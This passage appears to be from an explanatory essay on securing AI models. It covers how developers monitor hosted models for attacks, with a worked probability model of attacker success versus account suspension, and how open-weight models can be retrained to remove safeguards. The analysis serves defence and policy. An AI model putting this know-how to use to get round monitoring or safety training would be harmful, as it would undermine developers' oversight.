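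AI developers can watch for attacks on the models they host. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can test keys in private for years, but an attacker on a hosted model has to send every attempt to the developer's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into a model. Analysts can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, and may have evidence of an actual attack. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people.

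Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer blocks the account after a failed attempt with probability q. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + q − pq).

If p is 0.1 percent and q is 5 percent, this comes to about 2 percent. Without monitoring, the attacker would have an even chance of success after 693 tries, but with monitoring they would need about 35 accounts to have the same chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how monitoring could partly make up for a weak safeguard if new accounts are hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

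None of this protects a model once its developer has released the weights. An attacker can then work in private and change the model itself. Some researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful retraining, but Carlini said he and several students had retrained such models anyway. These defences are also hard to test because, as Rando and colleagues explain, testers have to search through possible changes to the model's parameters, a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of possible inputs.

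A released model is like an encrypted file that an attacker has already copied, because changing its status later cannot take it back. Its safety claim has to hold for as long as the model is useful to attackers, and developers have no easy equivalent of a longer key to ensure that it does.
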